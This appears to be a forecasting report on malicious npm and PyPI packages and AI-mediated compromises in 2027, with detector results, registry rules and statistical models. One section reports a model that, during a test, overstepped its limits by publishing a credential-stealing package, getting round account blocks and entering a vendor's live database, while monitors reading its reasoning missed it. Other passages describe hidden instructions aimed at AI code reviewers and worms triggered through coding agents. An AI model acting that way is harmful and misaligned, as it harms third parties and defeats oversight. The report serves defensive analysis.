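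Sonatype says this "does not prove AI caused the shift", although it thinks attackers can test more variants when code is easier to produce. Its research methods also changed over the period, and analysts who look harder for hidden code will find more of it.

Another large sample gives a lower share of disguised malware. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,420 malicious npm versions and found no evasion technique in 80.3% of them. It also found that malware became simpler for a time. The score of one detector trained on older samples fell from 87% in 2021 to 39% in 2023, because attackers had switched to short code that resembled ordinary packages. Both accounts can be true, since the rise Sonatype reported came later and its advisories group related packages. Well-hidden malware is probably underrepresented in both sets.

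Disguise matters to the forecast mainly if it keeps packages online longer, which neither source measured. If disguised packages stay online twice as long as undisguised ones, a rise in their share from 40% to 60% would increase the average time online by 14%, from 1.4 to 1.6 times that of an undisguised package. If they stay online three times as long, the increase would be 22%.

According to AWS, AI could make malicious packages harder to detect. Analysts used to recognise many of them by broken language, thin documentation or a function copied from earlier malware. Attackers can now generate thousands of lines of tidy code around a backdoor, with believable documentation and an invented maintainer, and make every copy different. AWS also sees attackers split one attack across several packages. One stores encrypted data, another contains the code to decrypt it, and a third runs the result,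 so a scanner that checks packages one at a time finds little wrong with any of them.

These are a security team's observations, without counts, and several describe what attackers can do rather than how often they do it. AI could also raise the number of advisories without any increase in danger. Sonatype groups packages partly by shared code, so a campaign that would once have produced one advisory might produce ten if AI rewrites the code in each package.

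The growth trend in advisories already includes AI's effect up to the spring of 2026, so a further multiplier for AI should cover only its additional effect after that. A range of 1.0 to 1.2 for this multiplier is a judgement, and a forecaster who extrapolates the rapid growth of 2024 and 2025 should use 1.0.

### Worms that start through coding tools

Some recent worms run when a developer opens a project, even if the developer installs no packages. Coding tools read settings from the project's folder when they start, and those settings can include commands.

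In June 2026, a worm called Miasma spread through 57 npm packages and also wrote itself directly into GitHub projects. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* reports that a change titled as a dependency update added no dependencies and instead planted a program that would start through Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code or the project's own test command. *ChainDrop* (Fogel, 2026) reports that the settings the keyv worm changed in August could similarly start the malware when a Claude Code session began or VS Code opened the folder.

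The security firm SafeDep reported the October case, testmetest, on 21 and 22 October as an apparent trial run without real victims. JFrog then found that the attackers had altered 42 GitHub projects belonging to 11 genuine owners, according to dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026). The attackers had held hijacked accounts since July and used a script to alter many projects in late September, copying dates from each project's history so that the changes seemed old. On npm they used 25 package names, 15 of which had versions that JFrog confirmed as malicious.

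The malware stayed inactive in containers, build systems and machines that looked like a researcher's. Its encrypted files were about 13 megabytes each, too large for GitHub's code search to index. Nobody knows how many developers it reached. Some coding tools ask whether the user trusts a project before running its commands, which may have stopped some infections.

Compromises of this kind don't meet the definition of AI-mediated, because no model chose, recommended or installed a package. VS Code can trigger the same malware without an assistant. When the malware comes from a GitHub project, these compromises also fall outside the chain from upload to compromise, so registry download counts and takedown times don't include them, and npm's block on install scripts doesn't stop them. A forecaster should add them as a separate item of unknown size.

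Infosecurity Magazine's *Shai-Hulud-Like Worm Targets Developers via npm and AI Tools* describes an earlier worm, SANDWORM_MODE, found in at least 19 npm packages. It added malicious MCP servers to the settings of AI assistants and stole keys for nine language model providers.

The earlier base rate for worms, four in twelve months, left out Miasma and the worm of May 2026. If those two count as separate campaigns, the total is six, or 1.5 a quarter, and the chance of at least one worm in three months rises from 63% to 78%.

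### A model that published malware

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains how its model Claude Mythos 5 came to upload a malicious package to PyPI during a security test. The test required the model to break into a fictional company. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

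The model read in a document that one of the company's users regularly installed a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Its plan was to register that name, publish code that would steal credentials and wait for the user to install it. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account. It tried several email providers, looked for a phone number and searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. It then found a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked, and published three versions of the package.

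Fifteen outside machines installed the package, which PyPI removed within an hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages to study them. If so, there were no compromises, rather than the 14 that earlier accounts allowed for. The package still caused harm, because one scanner leaked its credentials and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database.

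The model kept writing that the internet around it was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the session with clearer signs that the system was real, the model usually carried on. It abandoned the original upload only when it was told explicitly that the host was on the public internet. In a later simulation of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

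The incident shows that a model can carry out the attacker's part of the chain without help, from choosing a name to collecting credentials, but not how often criminals use models this way. Opening an account was the obstacle that took longest, and a human attacker can do that in advance. The 15 installs give a rough count of the scanners that run a new PyPI package within an hour. Forecasters should subtract these scanners from any count of infected machines.

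### How well detectors find malware

Guo and colleagues ran 11 detectors on their malicious npm versions and on 7,288 popular harmless packages. IntelGuard, which gives a language model descriptions of known malware to compare with the code, did best and caught 93.8% of the malicious versions. GuardDog, a conventional open-source tool that follows data through the code, caught 89.9% and needed less than three seconds per package.

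A third tool, SocketAI, used the same language model as IntelGuard but caught only 44.4%. It instructed the model to challenge its own findings, which led the model to withdraw correct ones, and it skipped files in large packages. Knowing which model an AI reviewer uses is therefore little help in predicting how well it will work.

False alarms limit what a registry can do with such a tool. IntelGuard flagged 108 harmless packages, or 1.5% of the harmless ones it checked. At that rate, it would have raised about 166,000 false alarms on the 11.18 million npm releases of 2025. If npm received the 10,819 malicious packages that ReversingLabs counted, about 10,000 alarms would have been correct, or one in 17. The real share of correct alarms is probably higher, because popular packages set off more false alarms than others.

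The agents in *CHASE* come closer to what automatic blocking requires. A supervising model plans the analysis and passes decoding and web searches to two other models. On 500 malicious and 2,500 harmless PyPI packages, the system caught 98.4% of the malware and raised two false alarms, taking a median of 4.5 minutes per package. At these rates, screening the 130,000 projects that PyPI gained in 2025 would have taken one machine a little over a year and produced about 100 false alarms.

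CHASE reads only the files that run during installation or import. An earlier study found that 87.6% of malicious PyPI packages start their attack in those files. If CHASE missed all the others, it would catch about 86% of malicious packages. The tests also favored both AI systems because the malware was already known. IntelGuard's library of threat reports may describe some of the same packages, and CHASE can look up whether other firms have flagged a web address. Fewer of these reports and flags would be available at the start of a new attack.

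Suppose PyPI had screened each release with a system that caught 86% of malware in 4.5 minutes, and had quarantined it at once. The expected number of exposed installs in the LiteLLM attack would have been about 20,000 instead of 119,000, a reduction of 83%. Nearly all of the remaining exposure comes from the chance of missing the malware. PyPI's current automatic quarantine shortens only the time after the first report. Registries may also hesitate to let software block a new release of a package with millions of users. The multiplier would be about 0.6 if this kind of screening covered half of all attacks in 2027, and 1.0 if it covered none.

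Current practice falls well short of the laboratory results. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that four npm releases got past npm's malware scanning in September 2026, even though they carried a worm payload that researchers had already documented. The payload had last appeared 111 days earlier.

Attackers can also try to mislead an AI reviewer. AWS expects more packages to contain hidden instructions, in comments or documentation, to skip a file or approve the code, but it gives no count of such packages. Anthropic found a related weakness in a different kind of reviewer when it tested new monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript from its incident. The monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the attack because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

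DeepSeek made the opposite mistake in 11 of the 60 runs on GitHub Actions and Maven. It suspected that YUL's genuine warnings were a planted attack, partly because they mentioned releases newer than its training data. A model could similarly distrust a warning about a malicious package.

### New rules at npm and PyPI

In late 2025, npm made stolen publishing credentials less useful. Programs publish packages with tokens, which are long passwords that work without a person present. From November, new tokens that could publish required two-factor authentication by default, and existing ones could last no more than 90 days (GitHub, *npm security update*, 2025). The older "classic" tokens stopped working in December (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

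Automated builds could still use tokens that bypass the second factor. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) says these tokens can no longer create other tokens or add maintainers, abilities that had let a thief turn one leaked token into control of an account. The next restriction matters more for 2027. Gooding's *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default* (2026) reports that npm plans to remove these tokens' ability to publish directly around January 2027. They will still be able to submit a release, but a person will have to approve it before it becomes public. A worm that relies on stolen tokens would then have to wait for a person's approval at each new package.

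Hijackers can also publish through maintainers' own build systems, as many worms did in the past year. Some of the worms' releases carried valid provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. That record is little help once an attacker controls the build system. Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm* describes one release with valid provenance.

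Trusted publishing identified a project by its GitHub address instead of its permanent ID number. Bloom found that this left more than 1,500 packages open to attack by outsiders. According to Adebayo, GitHub fixed the flaw on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported it. Together, the new rules might reduce npm hijacks by between 0% and 30%. This range is a judgement that takes into account that attackers can still obtain an approval by deceiving maintainers in person, as in the axios case.

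PyPI made its main changes earlier. The technical blogger Robert lists trusted publishing in 2023 and mandatory two-factor authentication from January 2024, followed by signed records of origin and a freeze on releases after fourteen days. The 2026 base rate for PyPI already reflects most of these changes, so no further multiplier is needed.

npm version 12 blocks install scripts, and it also blocks dependencies fetched from Git or from web addresses, which is how the PhantomRaven packages brought in their real code. It also stops a build step that npm used to start automatically whenever a package contained a file called binding.gyp. Miasma used that step to avoid scanners.

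How much this reduces compromises depends on three quantities: the share of malware that runs during installation (*h*), the share of npm installs that use the new defaults (*u*), and the share of affected attackers who switch to another trigger (*w*):

multiplier = 1 − *h* × *u* × (1 − *w*)

Guo and colleagues found an install script in 81.6% of their malicious versions, while Sonatype says 53% of the malicious packages it analysed in 2025 targeted developers' machines at install time. We use these figures for *h*, but the values for *u* and *w* are guesses. The multiplier is 0.66 with *h* at 82%, *u* at 60% and *w* at 30%, and 0.97 with *h* at 53%, *u* at 20% and *w* at 70%.

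Coding agents could weaken version 12's new default, which is to skip an unapproved script with a warning and complete the installation. A package that needed the script may then fail when the program loads it, and an agent told to get the project working might approve the script to fix the error. No study has yet measured how often that happens.

### Multipliers for 2027

Each range applies only to the link named beside it. The ranges for disguise and screening both concern time online and are not independent, because better disguise makes screening less effective.

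| Effect | What it multiplies | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents choose outdated versions | Agents' installs of newly hijacked releases on npm and PyPI | 0.95–1.0 | Sharma and colleagues: none in 61 runs |
| Agents replace people as installers | Compromises per install | 0.94–1.17 | Judgement, with the vulnerability ratio from Singla and colleagues as a loose guide |
| Agents increase the number of installs | Installs per hour | 1.0–1.4 | Judgement |
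| AI helps attackers publish more | Malicious uploads, beyond the existing trend | 1.0–1.2 | Judgement |
| Attackers disguise malware better | Time online, mainly for new packages | 1.0–1.2 | Shares from Sonatype; effect on time online is judgement |
| Registries screen with AI and quarantine automatically | Time online | 0.6–1.0 | Detection rate from *CHASE*; adoption is judgement |
| npm restricts publishing tokens | Number of hijacks on npm | 0.7–1.0 | Judgement |
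| npm blocks install scripts | Share of npm installs in which the code runs | 0.66–0.97 | Share of malware from Guo and colleagues and Sonatype; uptake and attackers' response are judgement |
| Worms start through coding tools | Nothing in this chain; a separate addition | Unknown | No count of victims |

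## Combining the estimates into a forecast

Of the three questions for 2027, the one about Sonatype's advisories is the easiest to forecast because it continues a published series. The forecast starts from the trend in that series, allows for bursts and changes in detection, and adds only the part of AI's effect that the trend doesn't already include. No such series exists for AI-mediated compromises, so a forecaster has to estimate the number from each channel and add the estimates together.

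### Choosing a trend

Sonatype issued 3,430 advisories in 2025. If that number grows 54% a year, the average rate for the full count since 2022, it would reach about 8,200 in 2027. If it grows 15% a year, the rate for distinct payloads excluding mass campaigns, it would reach about 4,500.

The 54% rate is based on the same count as the question, but it averages two periods with different growth rates. Sonatype's PDF edition describes advisories as "relatively stable" from 2021 to 2023 and then accelerating sharply from 2024.

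A second series, from GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, helps date the jump. It gives 1,703 malware advisories for npm in 2023, 4,268 in 2024 and 7,197 in 2025, so growth slowed from 151% to 69%. If Sonatype's count also grew by 69% in 2025, it was about 2,030 in 2024. Sonatype's published totals leave 3,524 advisories for 2020, 2024 and the first five months of 2026 together. Subtracting the 2024 estimate leaves at most about 1,490 for those five months, or 298 a month, compared with 286 a month in 2025. On this estimate, growth had almost stopped by the spring of 2026.

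The PDF edition gives higher figures, 4,001 advisories for 2025 and a baseline of 1,004 a year, which leaves even fewer for the same three periods, only 2,734. Early 2026 could have matched the pace of 2025 only if 2024 had at most about 1,070 advisories, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp acceleration in that year.

The fast rate still deserves some weight because researchers will keep finding malicious packages from early 2026, and because public records surged in June and July of that year, after Sonatype's data end.

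GitHub's three numbers allow a small test of blending the two rates. Continuing the 151% growth from 2024 would have predicted 10,700 advisories for 2025, which is 49% too high. Assuming no growth would have predicted 4,268, which is 41% too low. The geometric mean of the two, about 6,760, was only 6% too low, but one good result is little evidence that it would work as well in other years.

A study of a different kind of security data also gives reason for caution about trends. In *Borrowing Strength Across Vulnerabilities*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) used nine models to forecast sightings of individual software flaws (mentions, scans or exploitation) over the next seven days, making 2,296 forecasts with each model. They scored each model by how far its forecasts were from the outcomes, in sightings a day. A model with a constant rate scored 0.377, and the same model with a fitted time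 trend scored 4.532, twelve times worse. A plain seven-day average did best, at 0.274. The trend model failed because it fitted a slope to a burst of sightings and then extended it. That problem also applies to two-year forecasts, despite the very different time horizon.

Giving 54% a weight of one third and 15% a weight of two thirds fits this evidence. These weights are a judgement, and someone who distrusts the estimate for early 2026 could reasonably weight the two figures equally.

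### Allowing for bursts

The Poisson distribution describes events that arrive independently at a constant rate. Its variance equals its mean, so with an expected 5,800 advisories the standard deviation would be √5,800, or about 76. An 80% range would run from about 5,700 to 5,900, which is implausibly narrow.

Sonatype's raw package counts show how badly the assumption can fail. The counts come from the firm's *Malware Targeting Developers Reaches 845K Packages* (2025), *Open Source Malware Surges 140% in Q3* (2025) and its two indexes for 2026. The count for the fourth quarter of 2025 is the difference between running totals.

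| Quarter | New malicious packages |
|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 16,279 |
| July to September 2025 | 34,319 |
| October to December 2025 | About 356,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 21,764 |
| April to June 2026 | More than 453,000 |

The average of the five quarterly counts is about 176,000. A Poisson distribution would put nearly every quarter within 1,300 of that average, but all five differed from it by more than 140,000. A single campaign can account for much of a quarter's count. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware at the Gate* counts 169,538 packages from the IndonesianFoods token flood, nearly half of the total for late 2025.

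Attacks also cause further attacks. The thieves who compromised Trivy used what they stole to reach LiteLLM, and a worm does the same thing automatically. According to *An expansion formula for Hawkes processes and application to cyber-insurance derivatives* (2021), a Poisson model may underestimate risk for this reason. The paper uses a Hawkes process instead, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Hawkes models suit clustered incidents well, while models borrowed from epidemiology can follow one outbreak over a limited time, according to *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (2026). Both kinds of model need the timing of individual attacks, which an annual total doesn't contain.

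The negative binomial distribution is simpler and needs only one extra number, α:

variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the mean. When α is zero, the distribution is Poisson, and a larger α makes both quiet and very busy periods more common. The five quarters above give an α of about 1.4.

The negative binomial has been used for security incidents before. *Hype and heavy tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) studied ten years of publicly reported data breaches in the United States. The negative binomial closely fitted the number of breaches per day, while a statistical test rejected the Poisson with a p-value below one in a billion. The paper suggests that different organisations and attackers have different rates, and that mixing those rates produces more spread than a Poisson would.

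Worms show the difference clearly. At the previous section's rate of six worms a year, the average is 1.5 per quarter. The α of 1 in the table is an assumption.

| Worms in one quarter | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 40% |
| Four or more | 7% | 13% |
| Six or more | 0.4% | 5% |

Both columns have the same mean, but the chance of at least one worm in a quarter falls from 78% to 60%, and the chance of six or more rises about tenfold.

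A log-normal range is accurate enough for large annual totals. A quantity is log-normal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, so errors are ratios, such as half or double, instead of fixed amounts. With 5,800 expected advisories and an α of 0.04, the negative binomial's standard deviation is about 1,160, or 20% of the mean. Nearly all of that spread comes from the αμ² term, and a log-normal with the same 20% spread gives almost the same range. A forecaster needs the negative binomial for small counts, such as worms or confirmed cases, where zero is a real possibility.

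The α of 0.04 for advisories is a judgement. It is far below the 1.4 for raw packages because Sonatype groups related packages into one advisory, which removes much of the burstiness from the counts.

### Counting AI's effect only once

The advisory counts for 2024 and 2025 already reflect whatever help attackers got from AI. Suppose that, without AI, advisories would have grown by 25% a year since 2022. AI then accounts for the rest of the 54% annual growth, a factor of 1.54 ÷ 1.25, or about 1.24 a year. Over two more years that factor compounds to 1.53, which the forecast of 8,200 already includes.

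Somebody who now multiplies 8,200 by 1.5 "for AI" gets 12,300 and has counted the same effect twice. Two calculations avoid the error:

- Start from 3,430, grow it at 25% for two years, and multiply by AI's full contribution of 1.53. The result is 8,200.
- Start from the observed trend of 54% and multiply only by AI's contribution beyond that trend.

The second approach is more practical, since nobody knows the growth rate without AI. The extra multiplier is also small unless AI's contribution speeds up a lot. If that contribution rose from 24% to 30% a year, the multiplier for 2027 would be (1.30 ÷ 1.24)², or about 1.1.

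Published estimates of AI's effect on cyberattacks can cause the same mistake. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of different attacks. Each multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage, and compares the result with a baseline in which attackers use little or no AI. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the total risk. A forecaster can't apply those increases to a count from 2025, because that count already includes some of AI's effect. Murray and colleagues also advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

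### Simulating the 2027 total

A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for every uncertain input, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times. The spread of the results is the forecast. For Sonatype's 2027 total, each run starts from 3,430 and takes four steps:

1. **Growth.** A third of the runs use the fast trend and the rest use the slow one. The annual rate varies around the trend, with 80% of draws between 31% and 82% in fast runs and between −3% and 35% in slow ones. The same rate applies in both years.
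2. **Detection effort.** The run multiplies the count by a factor with a median of 1 and an 80% range of 0.68 to 1.47.
3. **Bursts.** It multiplies by a factor with a standard deviation of 20%, for an 80% range of 0.77 to 1.29.
4. **AI beyond the trend.** Slow runs multiply by a number between 1.0 and 1.2, the range from the previous section. Fast runs use 1.0, because they already extend the growth of the AI years.

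Most of the other multipliers for 2027 don't apply to the number of advisories Sonatype writes. They change how long packages stay online, how many people install them or whether the code runs.

The detection factor has a median of 1 because the trend already includes past improvements in detection, so the factor covers only a change in their pace. AI's multiplier is small for the same reason. The detection factor's width is based on experience with forecasts of CVEs, the public identifiers for software vulnerabilities. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (Gamblin, 2026) reports 20,293 new CVEs from January to April 2026, 46% more than the forecast of 13,873. GitHub and VulnCheck, two organisations that assign CVEs, had expanded their work and added more than 4,300 that were not in the forecast. Many of GitHub's were for old advisories that had never had a CVE number.

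The size of that forecast's error depends on which version is used. Gamblin compares the outcome with an annual forecast of 43,757 from FIRST, an international association of security response teams. But Computer Weekly (2026) reports FIRST's median for 2026 as about 59,000, with an upper limit near 118,000. Gamblin's revised projection of 65,632 is 50% above the forecast Gamblin cites and 11% above the median Computer Weekly reports. The larger error is the safer guide for Sonatype's series, because a single firm can change its methods suddenly.

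These inputs give a median of 5,800 advisories and an 80% range of 3,100 to 11,300. A forecaster can find which input affects the forecast most by fixing each in turn at the low and high ends of its range and letting the others vary.

| Input | Low and high values | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Growth over two years | 0% and 174% | 3,800 and 9,400 |
| Detection effort | 0.68 and 1.47 | 3,900 and 8,500 |
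| Bursts | 0.77 and 1.29 | 4,500 and 7,500 |
| AI beyond the trend | 1.0 and 1.2 | 5,400 and 6,200 |

The forecast depends most on growth, closely followed by how hard Sonatype looks for malware. It depends least on AI's additional effect, so even a very good estimate of that effect would barely narrow the forecast.

### Testing the method on 2025

A forecaster at the end of 2023 would have seen three stable years, so the natural median for 2025 would have been Sonatype's average of 931 advisories. The same uncertainties about growth, detection and bursts would have given an 80% range of about 530 to 1,650, but the actual total was 3,430.

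GitHub's npm series moved just as far from its starting point.

| Series | Forecast for 2025, assuming no change | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype, all registries | 931 | 3,430 | 3.7 times too low |
| GitHub, npm | 1,703 | 7,197 | 4.2 times too low |

Counts can also fall abruptly. Simple typosquats on npm, PyPI and RubyGems declined by more than 70% from 2023 to 2024, according to ReversingLabs, so a forecast of no change would have been more than three times the actual 2024 count.

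Including GitHub's 2022 figure would have made the forecast much less accurate. GitHub recorded 7,433 advisories that year because it was loading historical malware into a new database. A trend line through 2022 and 2023 would have fallen by 77% a year and predicted about 90 advisories for 2025, one-eightieth of the actual number. GitHub says it has since begun importing OpenSSF's records for other registries, so extending the series consistently requires counting only npm advisories.

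The three misses all come from the same two years, so they are not independent tests. They still show that the simulated range is too narrow, because the 2024 jump had a chance of less than one in 500 in the simulation.

Counts of CVEs can be far steadier. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (Leverett, Rhode and Wedgbury, 2020) came within 3% of the true total on average when forecasting a year ahead. But the number of published CVEs in its data shifted abruptly to a new level around 2005, 2014 and 2017. That is three shifts in the 18 year-to-year changes from 2002 to 2020, or one in six. At that rate, the chance of at least one shift over two years is 1 − (5/6)², or 31%.

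To better reflect the uncertainty, the simulation also multiplies the count by a large random factor, typically between 0.4 and 2.5, in 30% of runs. The median stays at 5,800, but the 80% range widens to 2,600 to 13,400. The 2027 total has about a 19% chance of being below 3,430 and about the same chance of exceeding 10,000.

With this change, the method would have given the 2025 outcome a chance of about one in 33, which is still a miss. The comparison also makes the new version look better than it is, because the original method's miss on that same outcome prompted the change.

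The wider range is a prediction interval, a range for the number that Sonatype will publish. Leverett and colleagues distinguish it from a confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty about the average and is always narrower. Forecasters who report a confidence interval instead will seem more precise than they are.

### Adding up AI-mediated compromises

The second forecast is the number of machines with an AI-mediated compromise in 2027, estimated route by route.

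The estimate of about 90 malicious slopsquatting registrations per half-year is a rough ceiling. At 40 real installs each, 180 registrations a year would lead to 7,200 compromises. The smaller list of names that current models invent gives 6 registrations, which would lead to 120 compromises at 20 installs each.

**Unowned names in company documentation.** An attacker who claimed every abandoned package name in the experiment that Schneier described might get 300 to 2,400 installs. The geometric mean of those two figures is about 850. We judge that there is a 30% chance that somebody does this in 2027, so the expected number of installs is about 250.

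Coding agents sometimes install a hijacked release without being asked, as in GitGuardian's LiteLLM case. Together, the LiteLLM and axios attacks exposed roughly 137,000 installs. If exposure is the same in 2027, agents make 30% of the installs, and half of those are on separate machines where the malicious code runs, about 20,500 compromises will involve an agent. Most of these would have happened without an agent. If 5% would not have, agents will add about 1,000 compromises. The increase is about 200 if the share is 1%, and 4,100 if it is 20%.

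| Route | Low | Central | High | Least certain term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slopsquatting | 0 | 120 | 7,200 | Malicious registrations and real installs of each |
| Unowned names in documentation | 0 | 250 | 2,400 | Whether attackers claim the names |
| Unasked installs of hijacked releases | 200 | 1,000 | 4,100 | Share that would not have happened anyway |
| Poisoned manuals, setup instructions and skills | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Tasks in which an agent reads planted text |
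| Total of the first three | 200 | About 1,400 | 13,700 | |

The low and high totals are not an 80% range, because all three routes are unlikely to reach the same extreme together. The totals also leave out the fourth route, for which an earlier calculation gave between 0.05 and 81,000 compromises in a million tasks that planted text could reach. One compromise for every 700 of those tasks would double the central total.

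The forecast depends far more on the share of installs that would not otherwise have happened than on the multipliers for 2027. The multipliers for more installs by agents and faster screening nearly cancel, giving a combined factor of about 0.9 at the midpoints of their ranges. Applying that factor to the hijacked releases removes fewer than 100 compromises. The share of installs has not been measured, and raising it from 1% to 20% adds 3,900 compromises.

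Murray and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked nine security experts to estimate AI's effect on one type of attack. The experts' answers varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%. Asking experts is still a reasonable way to fill a gap. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US nuclear regulator does this for power plants and argues that early AI risk models will have to as well. For the share of unasked installs, though, a few hundred agent logs recorded during a known attack would give a better estimate than any panel.

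The question for the judge counts only campaigns with a confirmed case, which makes it much narrower. One campaign from 2026 would qualify. Doubling that count for 2027 allows for more use of agents and for investigators having begun to look for them, though the factor of two is a guess. A negative binomial with a mean of 2 and an α of 1 gives a 33% chance of no confirmed campaign, a median of 1 and an 80% range of 0 to 5. A Poisson with the same mean would give only a 14% chance of none.

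This small number is consistent with the estimate of 1,400 compromises, because one campaign can compromise hundreds of machines and most compromises will never have a public report that shows what started the installation.

### Whether the data can show that AI caused the growth

Sonatype calls 2021 to 2023 the period before AI and the years from 2024 onwards the AI era. An estimate of AI's effect based on comparing the two periods would also include the effects of every other change since January 2024.

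The case for an AI effect rests on timing and on the malware itself. Advisories were flat for three years and then rose steeply just as coding assistants became common. GitHub's npm series more than doubled in the same year, so a change in Sonatype's methods can't fully explain the rise. Attackers also changed how they write malware. Fewer than 1% of Sonatype's advisories involved scrambled code before 2024, and the technique now appears more than eight times as often. The number of distinct payloads grew too, as one would expect if attackers can easily make disposable variants of the same attack by asking a model to rewrite their code.

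Advisories did not rise in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been public since November 2022. This is evidence against the theory that AI increases attacks. Attackers may have needed time to adopt ChatGPT, but if the theory allows for a delay of any length, almost any later rise would fit it.

Much of the later growth also has causes that don't require a language model. For example, the Lazarus group made renamed copies of a package, which takes only a short script. The mix of targets also didn't change much. Sonatype's advisories for malware aimed at developers rose from 581 in 2023 to 2,116 in 2025, but this was in proportion to the total, since 581 is 62% of the baseline average of 931 and 2,116 is 62% of 3,430. Sonatype nevertheless presents the rise as a shift in the attackers' strategy.

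Reporting effort explains another part. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Malware in Open Source Ecosystems Becomes Largest Threat to Supply Chains* (2026) cites an Endor Labs report that OSV's malware advisories increased 14-fold over two years. GitHub's advisories grew 4.2-fold and Sonatype's 3.7-fold over roughly the same time. A change in attacker activity alone can't explain three different increases. Most of the gap probably comes from the token-farming flood.

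The surge in CVEs in 2026 is a reason to interpret rising counts cautiously. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) attributes the surge to both AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. Gamblin attributes less than 1% of the total to AI discovery but expects that share to grow. Most of the excess came from two organisations cataloguing more. Edwards and colleagues found a similar problem with reports of an alarming rise in data breaches. In the underlying data, neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased over a decade.

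Security Boulevard reports that ReversingLabs' count for PyPI fell by 43% in 2025, while its count for npm doubled. The registries diverged even though developers used more AI in both languages and attackers could use the same models against both.

This split is often taken as proof that AI had no effect, but the arithmetic is less decisive. Suppose AI multiplied malicious uploads by the same factor *m* on both registries, and other causes multiplied them by *n* on npm and *p* on PyPI:

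*m* × *n* = 2.0 and *m* × *p* = 0.57

If AI had no effect, *m* is 1, and the other causes doubled npm's count and cut PyPI's by 43%. If AI raised uploads by half, *m* is 1.5, and the other causes raised npm's count by a third and cut PyPI's by 62%. Both values of *m* fit the data exactly, as does any other. Dividing one equation by the other cancels *m* and leaves *n* ÷ *p* = 3.5, so registry rules, single campaigns and detection made a 3.5-fold difference between npm and PyPI in one year. These data are not enough to determine whether AI raised uploads to both registries by 50% or had no effect.

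To estimate how much of the growth in malicious uploads is real, researchers could run one fixed detector over archived copies of everything published on npm and PyPI since 2022. This would remove the effect of changes in detection effort. Detectors trained on old malware miss newer kinds, so researchers should run an old and a new version side by side. The results would not show what caused the growth, because nobody can observe which attackers use AI.

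A randomized experiment could measure how coding agents affect installs of malicious packages. Many companies route downloads through a filter that blocks known malicious packages and logs each attempt. A company, or a security firm with many customers, could give coding agents to a random half of developers and compare the number of blocked attempts in each half. Detection, attackers and registry rules would be the same for both halves, so a lasting difference would come from the agents.

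To have an 80% chance of detecting that agents raise the rate by half, such a trial would need about 80 blocked attempts in the group without agents and 120 in the group with them. If one install in 100,000 is malicious and each machine makes 70 installs a month, that would take about 9,500 machines in each group for a year. The filter would miss malicious packages that nobody has identified yet, so the researchers should check the logs again some months later.

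## Choosing indicators and updating the forecast

Forecasts on the three questions for 2027 close on 31 December 2026. New figures will be published after that, and anyone using the forecast during 2027 needs to know which of them should change it. Deciding in advance how high or low a figure must be to change the forecast makes it harder to overreact to a headline or explain away an unwelcome result.

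### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator needs a fixed definition, but the definition of GitHub's malware advisory count changed in July 2026. On 28 July, GitHub announced in *Dependabot alerts on malicious packages across more ecosystems* (2026) that it now imports OpenSSF's records automatically, so a total for 2026 mixes two methods.

An indicator also needs to be published regularly. Sonatype's *Open Source Malware Index Q3 2025* (2025) reported 34,319 new packages for the quarter. The index for the second quarter of 2026 gives only a rounded running total, which is consistent with anywhere from about 453,000 to 553,000 new packages.

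When advisories rise, the forecaster has to find out why, because both more attacks and quicker detection can raise the count, and quicker detection reduces compromises. If malicious packages are also spending less time online, better detection is probably part of the reason.

Finally, the forecast has to change for some plausible value of the indicator. Agents' share of installs meets this condition. The estimate of about 1,000 compromises from unrequested installs of hijacked releases assumes that agents make 30% of installs, but nobody publishes the real share. Amplifying (2026) found an agent's mark on 17.8% of 1,990 recent public pull requests, and using that share would lower the estimate to about 610. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (Nesbitt, 2026) found marks on 3.72% of commits to important npm packages and 2.57% on PyPI. The npm figure would lower the estimate to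 about 130.

Both shares are probably too low. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million code repositories and found that no single detection method captures more than a fraction of agents' activity. Nesbitt's figures also depend heavily on a few projects. Only 687 of 3,533 active repositories had any sign of AI use, and ten of those 687 accounted for 40.8% of the signs.

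### Ten indicators

The revision levels below are judgements. Most are either roughly half or double the value used in the forecast, or a result that had less than a 10% chance under the forecast.

| Indicator | Source | Latest value | Revise the forecast if | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisories per quarter, without spam and with related packages grouped | OpenSSF's records, scaled to Sonatype's annual total | 858 on average in 2025 | Below 860 or above 2,500 for two quarters of 2027 | Better detection raises it; gaps in coverage lower it |
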